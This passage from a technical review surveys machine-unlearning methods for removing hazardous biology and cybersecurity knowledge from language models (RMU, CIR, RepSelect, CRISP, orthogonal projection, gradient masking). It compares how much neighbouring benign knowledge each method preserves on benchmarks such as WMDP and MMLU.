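Using a retain set closer to the target doesn't guarantee that RMU will spare neighbouring knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tried to remove multiplication and division from a small model while keeping addition and subtraction, which they included in the retain set. RMU left the model with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction. A method that trains the model to be as uncertain as possible on the forget text left it with 80%, and also removed more of its ability to multiply and divide.

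In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the forget set instead. Given only the word "biosecurity", GPT-4o-mini listed 10 subfields and then 20 topics in each for four audiences, from elementary school to PhD level. It then wrote five textbook chapters on every topic. The researchers used the 20,000 longest sentences as the forget set and kept Wikitext as the retain set.

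With RMU on Mistral-7B, the textbook and the original WMDP papers both lowered WMDP biology from 67.5% to 30.9%, which makes the side effects easy to compare:

| Mistral-7B | College biology | College medicine | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72.9 | 57.8 | 59.6 |
| RMU with WMDP papers | 60.4 | 44.3 | 56.9 |
| RMU with textbook | 66.0 | 53.6 | 58.4 |

The textbook nearly halved the loss in college biology, but the difference is only eight questions out of 144, which could be chance. The benefit didn't carry over to other methods. With ELM, college biology accuracy fell to 46.3% using the papers and 39.8% using the textbook. In computer security, RMU left Llama-3-8B at 25% with WMDP's forget set and 29% with a cybersecurity textbook, so neither forget set protected the subject.

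With the original papers, RMU lowered Mistral's college biology score by 12.5 points, more than twice the largest loss Li and colleagues reported. How well RMU preserves knowledge of that subject evidently depends on the model and the settings. Zhu and colleagues give no virology scores. Unlearning with a textbook that includes elementary chapters might protect introductory virology less than unlearning with research papers does.

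Neighbouring knowledge is hard to spare partly because of the WMDP forget sets. They consist mostly of benign text, as Sondej and Yang note, and they match the WMDP questions only loosely. *SHRED* (2026) searched them for words of at least seven letters from each correct answer. It found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidental. A method that removed exactly what the forget sets contain would therefore leave many questions answerable. To reduce accuracy to chance, a method has to damage related knowledge too, and nothing in the forget sets confines that damage to the hazardous part.

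Some of the test questions are harmless too. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), human raters judged that 20 of 128 cybersecurity questions tested nothing dangerous. One asks which command changes a file's permissions. Suppose a model starts at 58%, keeps that accuracy on the harmless questions and guesses on the rest. It should then score

(108 × 25% + 20 × 58%)/128 ≈ 30%

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* gives about 25% as the ideal score, but a model that scores 25% has probably lost some ordinary computing knowledge.

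### Removing shared directions from the update

Sondej and Yang's experiment with the capitals of France and Spain suggested a different remedy, which is to leave the shared part out of the update when two facts share most of their activations. Their method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), removes that part before it changes any weights.

For each token, a layer's weight update is the product of two vectors: the activation entering the layer and the gradient, which gives the direction in which the layer's output should change. CIR collects these vectors across the forget set and finds the directions along which they vary most. Directions common to many texts are unlikely to belong to a particular fact, so CIR removes the average and 24 of these directions from the activations, and the average and 36 directions from the gradients, then computes the update from what remains.

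A cruder version of this idea already worked on the facts about capitals. Sondej and Yang used the fact about Italy's capital to identify which rows and columns of the update affected similar facts, then blocked those rows and columns. This reduced the side effect on the fact about Spain from 33% to 5% of the effect on a paraphrase of the fact about France.

The full CIR method was tested on Llama-3.1-8B, with unlearning stopped once the model's loss on Wikitext had risen by 0.1%. Circuit Breakers, the best competing method, was allowed a rise of 3%. After a finetuning attack with related facts, CIR had still lowered WMDP accuracy about 80 times as much as Circuit Breakers in biology and 30 times as much in cybersecurity. But CIR had an easier task than RMU, because its forget set had three short sentences for each WMDP question and it removed selected facts instead of a whole area of expertise.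 It also used biology and computing web pages as retain sets. Wikitext loss is a poor measure of the effect on ordinary virology knowledge.

In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) examined what the shared directions represent. In Llama's activations on hazardous biology text, the strongest directions corresponded to words such as "virus", "RNA" and "outbreaks", along with "the" and "in". Weaker directions responded to specialised material such as "plasmid-only reverse genetics". This split is close to the boundary Li and colleagues wanted between introductory virology and expert precursors.

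RepSelect weakens the strong directions instead of deleting them. It replaces an activation **a** with

**a**′ = **a** − Σᵢ (1 − λ_min/λᵢ)(**a**·**v**ᵢ)**v**ᵢ

where the sum runs over the 512 strongest directions **v**ᵢ, λᵢ is the strength of each and λ_min is the strength of the weakest. A direction ten times as strong as the weakest keeps a tenth of its influence on the update. The gradients get the same treatment.

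Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with five other methods, including RMU, allowing each the same maximum change in the model's predictions on Wikitext. After an attempt to retrain the model, RepSelect still reduced the probability of unwanted answers 4 to 40 times as much as the best competitor, across three models and five datasets. MMLU stayed within 1–2% of the original, but RMU's overall scores were nearly as good, so this doesn't show whether knowledge of virology survived. The directions RepSelect avoids are a more encouraging, though indirect, sign that it did.

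### Suppressing recognisable features

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to choose what to suppress. This is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The features often correspond to topics a person can recognise.

CRISP runs the hazardous WMDP papers and the general biology papers through the model and selects the features that are active much more often and more strongly on the hazardous papers. It then finetunes the model to lower these features' activations on hazardous text while keeping the activations on general biology close to the original. The general biology papers, which serve as the retain set, are the collection that Li and colleagues prepared but didn't use.

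| Llama-3.1-8B | WMDP biology | High-school and college biology | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 |
| CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 |
| RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 |
| ELM | 41.4 | 62.2 | 55.3 |

On Llama, CRISP removed more hazardous biology knowledge than RMU and less than a third as much ordinary biology knowledge. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, ordinary biology scores fell by 0.8 points with CRISP and 6.5 with RMU, although RMU removed slightly more of the hazardous knowledge. CRISP had no such advantage in computer science on Llama. After unlearning cybersecurity, the model scored 53% on high-school and college computer science with CRISP and 55% with RMU, compared with 54% originally.

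Ashuach and colleagues didn't test whether unlearning preserved benign knowledge of virology or computer security. The features that CRISP suppressed include viral pathogens and disease transmission, which are central to introductory virology. But when they prompted Llama with "Viral replication requires host cells", the CRISP version continued with a coherent explanation of viral proteins, while the RMU version wrote gibberish. Across 100 biology prompts, the average fluency grade was 0.77 out of 2 with CRISP and 0.56 with RMU, both well below the original model's 1.24.

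### Forbidding changes to the neighbour

A stricter approach rules out any change along directions that benign text uses. The toy example shows what this costs. The hazardous text had the input **f** = (1, 0), its benign neighbour had **n** = (0.8, 0.6), and the update **vf**ᵀ moved the neighbour 80% as far as the hazardous text. To spare the neighbour completely, multiply the update by

P = I − **nn**ᵀ

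which removes the part of any input that points along **n**. Since P**n** = 0, the neighbour no longer moves. The hazardous text moves by

**v**(**f**ᵀP**f**) = (1 − 0.8²)**v** = 0.36**v**

so only 36% of the intended effect remains. Making the update 2.8 times larger restores the full effect but, as before, disturbs the distant text. With an overlap of 0.95 instead of 0.8, less than 10% of the effect would remain.

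*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) applies this idea to real models. The method runs 2,076 benign questions on dual-use topics through the model, finds the directions that account for 95% of the activations' squared length, and blocks changes along them. Earlier projection methods protected general web text, which Ronchetti argues leaves the benign knowledge closest to the hazardous knowledge unprotected.

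In the layers that the method changes, the protected directions take up 8% of the dimensions on average, leaving 92% free. How much of its effect the update keeps depends on how much of the hazardous activation lies in the free dimensions. In the toy example, the update lost 64% of its effect even though half the dimensions were free.

One version of the method edits the weights in a single step, removing the main hazardous directions wherever they fall outside the protected ones. Ronchetti tested it on cybersecurity:

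| Model | WMDP cybersecurity | All of MMLU | Benign questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.1 → 39.1 | 57.1 → 54.6 | 100 → 100 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 38.4 → 31.5 | 52.4 → 41.1 | 99.6 → 99.6 |

The last column counts questions that the model answered instead of refusing, whether or not the answers were right, so its near-perfect values don't show that the model kept its knowledge. MMLU measures correct answers, and scores on it fell for both models. The edit was barely selective on Granite, where it removed about half of the above-chance score on WMDP cybersecurity and about 40% of that on MMLU.

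A second version trains on hazardous text under the same restriction. On Qwen3.5-4B, it cut compliance with hazardous requests from 22.5% to 3.9%, but lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score only from 49.3% to 48.0%. Ronchetti concludes that it mainly steers the model towards refusing and leaves the facts in place. The paper doesn't compare either version with RMU. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reports lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU scores for its own projection method than for RMU, but its retain set is Wikitext, which gives neighbouring subjects no special protection.

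### Separating the subject during training

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes selective gradient masking, a method that separates knowledge during training so that it doesn't have to be separated afterwards. The method reserves a small part of every layer for the subject that developers may want to remove. Text labelled as being about that subject can update only the reserved part. Some of the other text trains the rest of the model with the reserved part switched off, and the remaining text can update all the weights. After training, setting the reserved weights to zero removes the subject.

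The test of masking used a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. Two comparison models were trained on filtered data. One had no biology articles, and the other, more strictly filtered, also had none on medicine, chemistry, or earth and environment. Judging by how well each model predicted text in those three neighbouring fields, masking preserved more knowledge of them than strict filtering did, but less than removing only the biology articles. The masked model also knew less biology than either filtered model.

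Even the weaker filter made the model worse at the neighbouring fields than no filter. Some loss near the target may be unavoidable, since a model trained without biology articles will probably do worse on medicine. Filtering real training data would also discard plenty of harmless text. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that catches 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous.

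Masking reduced general knowledge as much as training with about 5% less computing power would. It was much harder to reverse than RMU, since finetuning restored the model's original performance on biology after 350 steps with masking and 50 with RMU. But Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the model predicted text, not whether it could answer questions. Removing all of biology is also a coarser task than separating two kinds of virology. Developers have to choose the subject to remove before training begins, so masking can't repair an existing model.

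### Testing closer to the boundary

Better tests would at least show which methods spare the neighbours. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) groups the questions a model should still answer by how close they are in meaning to the unlearned topic. In its test on the Challenger disaster, two methods lowered accuracy on the topic to zero and kept MMLU within a point of the original 58%. But on the closest group, one method reduced accuracy from 44% to 8% and the other only to 32%. All the scores in that group are multiples of four, which suggests it has about 25 questions, but the gap between the methods is still large.

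*ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) tests whether a model can lose the harmful use of a concept and keep the benign one. Its benchmark has 2,583 pairs of harmful and benign texts covering 68 concepts, most commonly cybersecurity and social engineering. Each pair consists of a harmful answer from GPT-3.5 and a harmless counterpart written by GPT-5. Kale and Harris finetuned models on both kinds of text, then tried to make them unlearn the harmful ones. Their main score is the average helpfulness of answers to benign questions minus the average harmfulness of answers to harmful questions, each graded from 0 to 1.

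| Llama-3.1-8B | Helpfulness | Harmfulness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuned on both halves | 0.59 | 0.65 | −0.06 |
| Then unlearned with RMU | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Finetuned on the benign half only | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.62 |

RMU achieved half the separation of a model never finetuned on the harmful texts, even though every harmful text had a benign partner in the retain set. It was still the best of four unlearning methods on three of the four models. Its score rose with model size, from 0.26 on the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to 0.37 at 7 billion and 0.53 at 32 billion, so larger models may be easier to edit precisely.

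ConceptGuard leaves out explicit bioterrorism, so it provides little evidence about hazardous virology. Different models wrote its two halves, so differences in style may also have made them easier to separate. Ronchetti cites BLUR, a 2025 benchmark for overlapping forget and retain data, as further evidence that standard methods cannot easily suppress hazardous answers without harming closely related benign ones.

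No unlearning method can separate questions by intent when a harmful question and a benign one depend on the same fact, because deleting the fact damages both answers. Answering only the benign question requires the model to assess the request, or the company to decide which users should get an answer.

### Giving vetted users the full model

Li and colleagues chose the second option, reserving the full model for approved users. Selective gradient masking could reduce the training required because, as Shilov and colleagues point out, one training run produces both a full model and a restricted one.

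The company would have to verify who its customers are, decide which kinds of work qualify and watch for stolen or shared accounts. It would also need a policy for people with a good reason but no institution to vouch for them, such as independent security researchers. Less precise unlearning would make this task larger, because the public model would lose more ordinary virology and computer security and more people would have a legitimate reason to apply.
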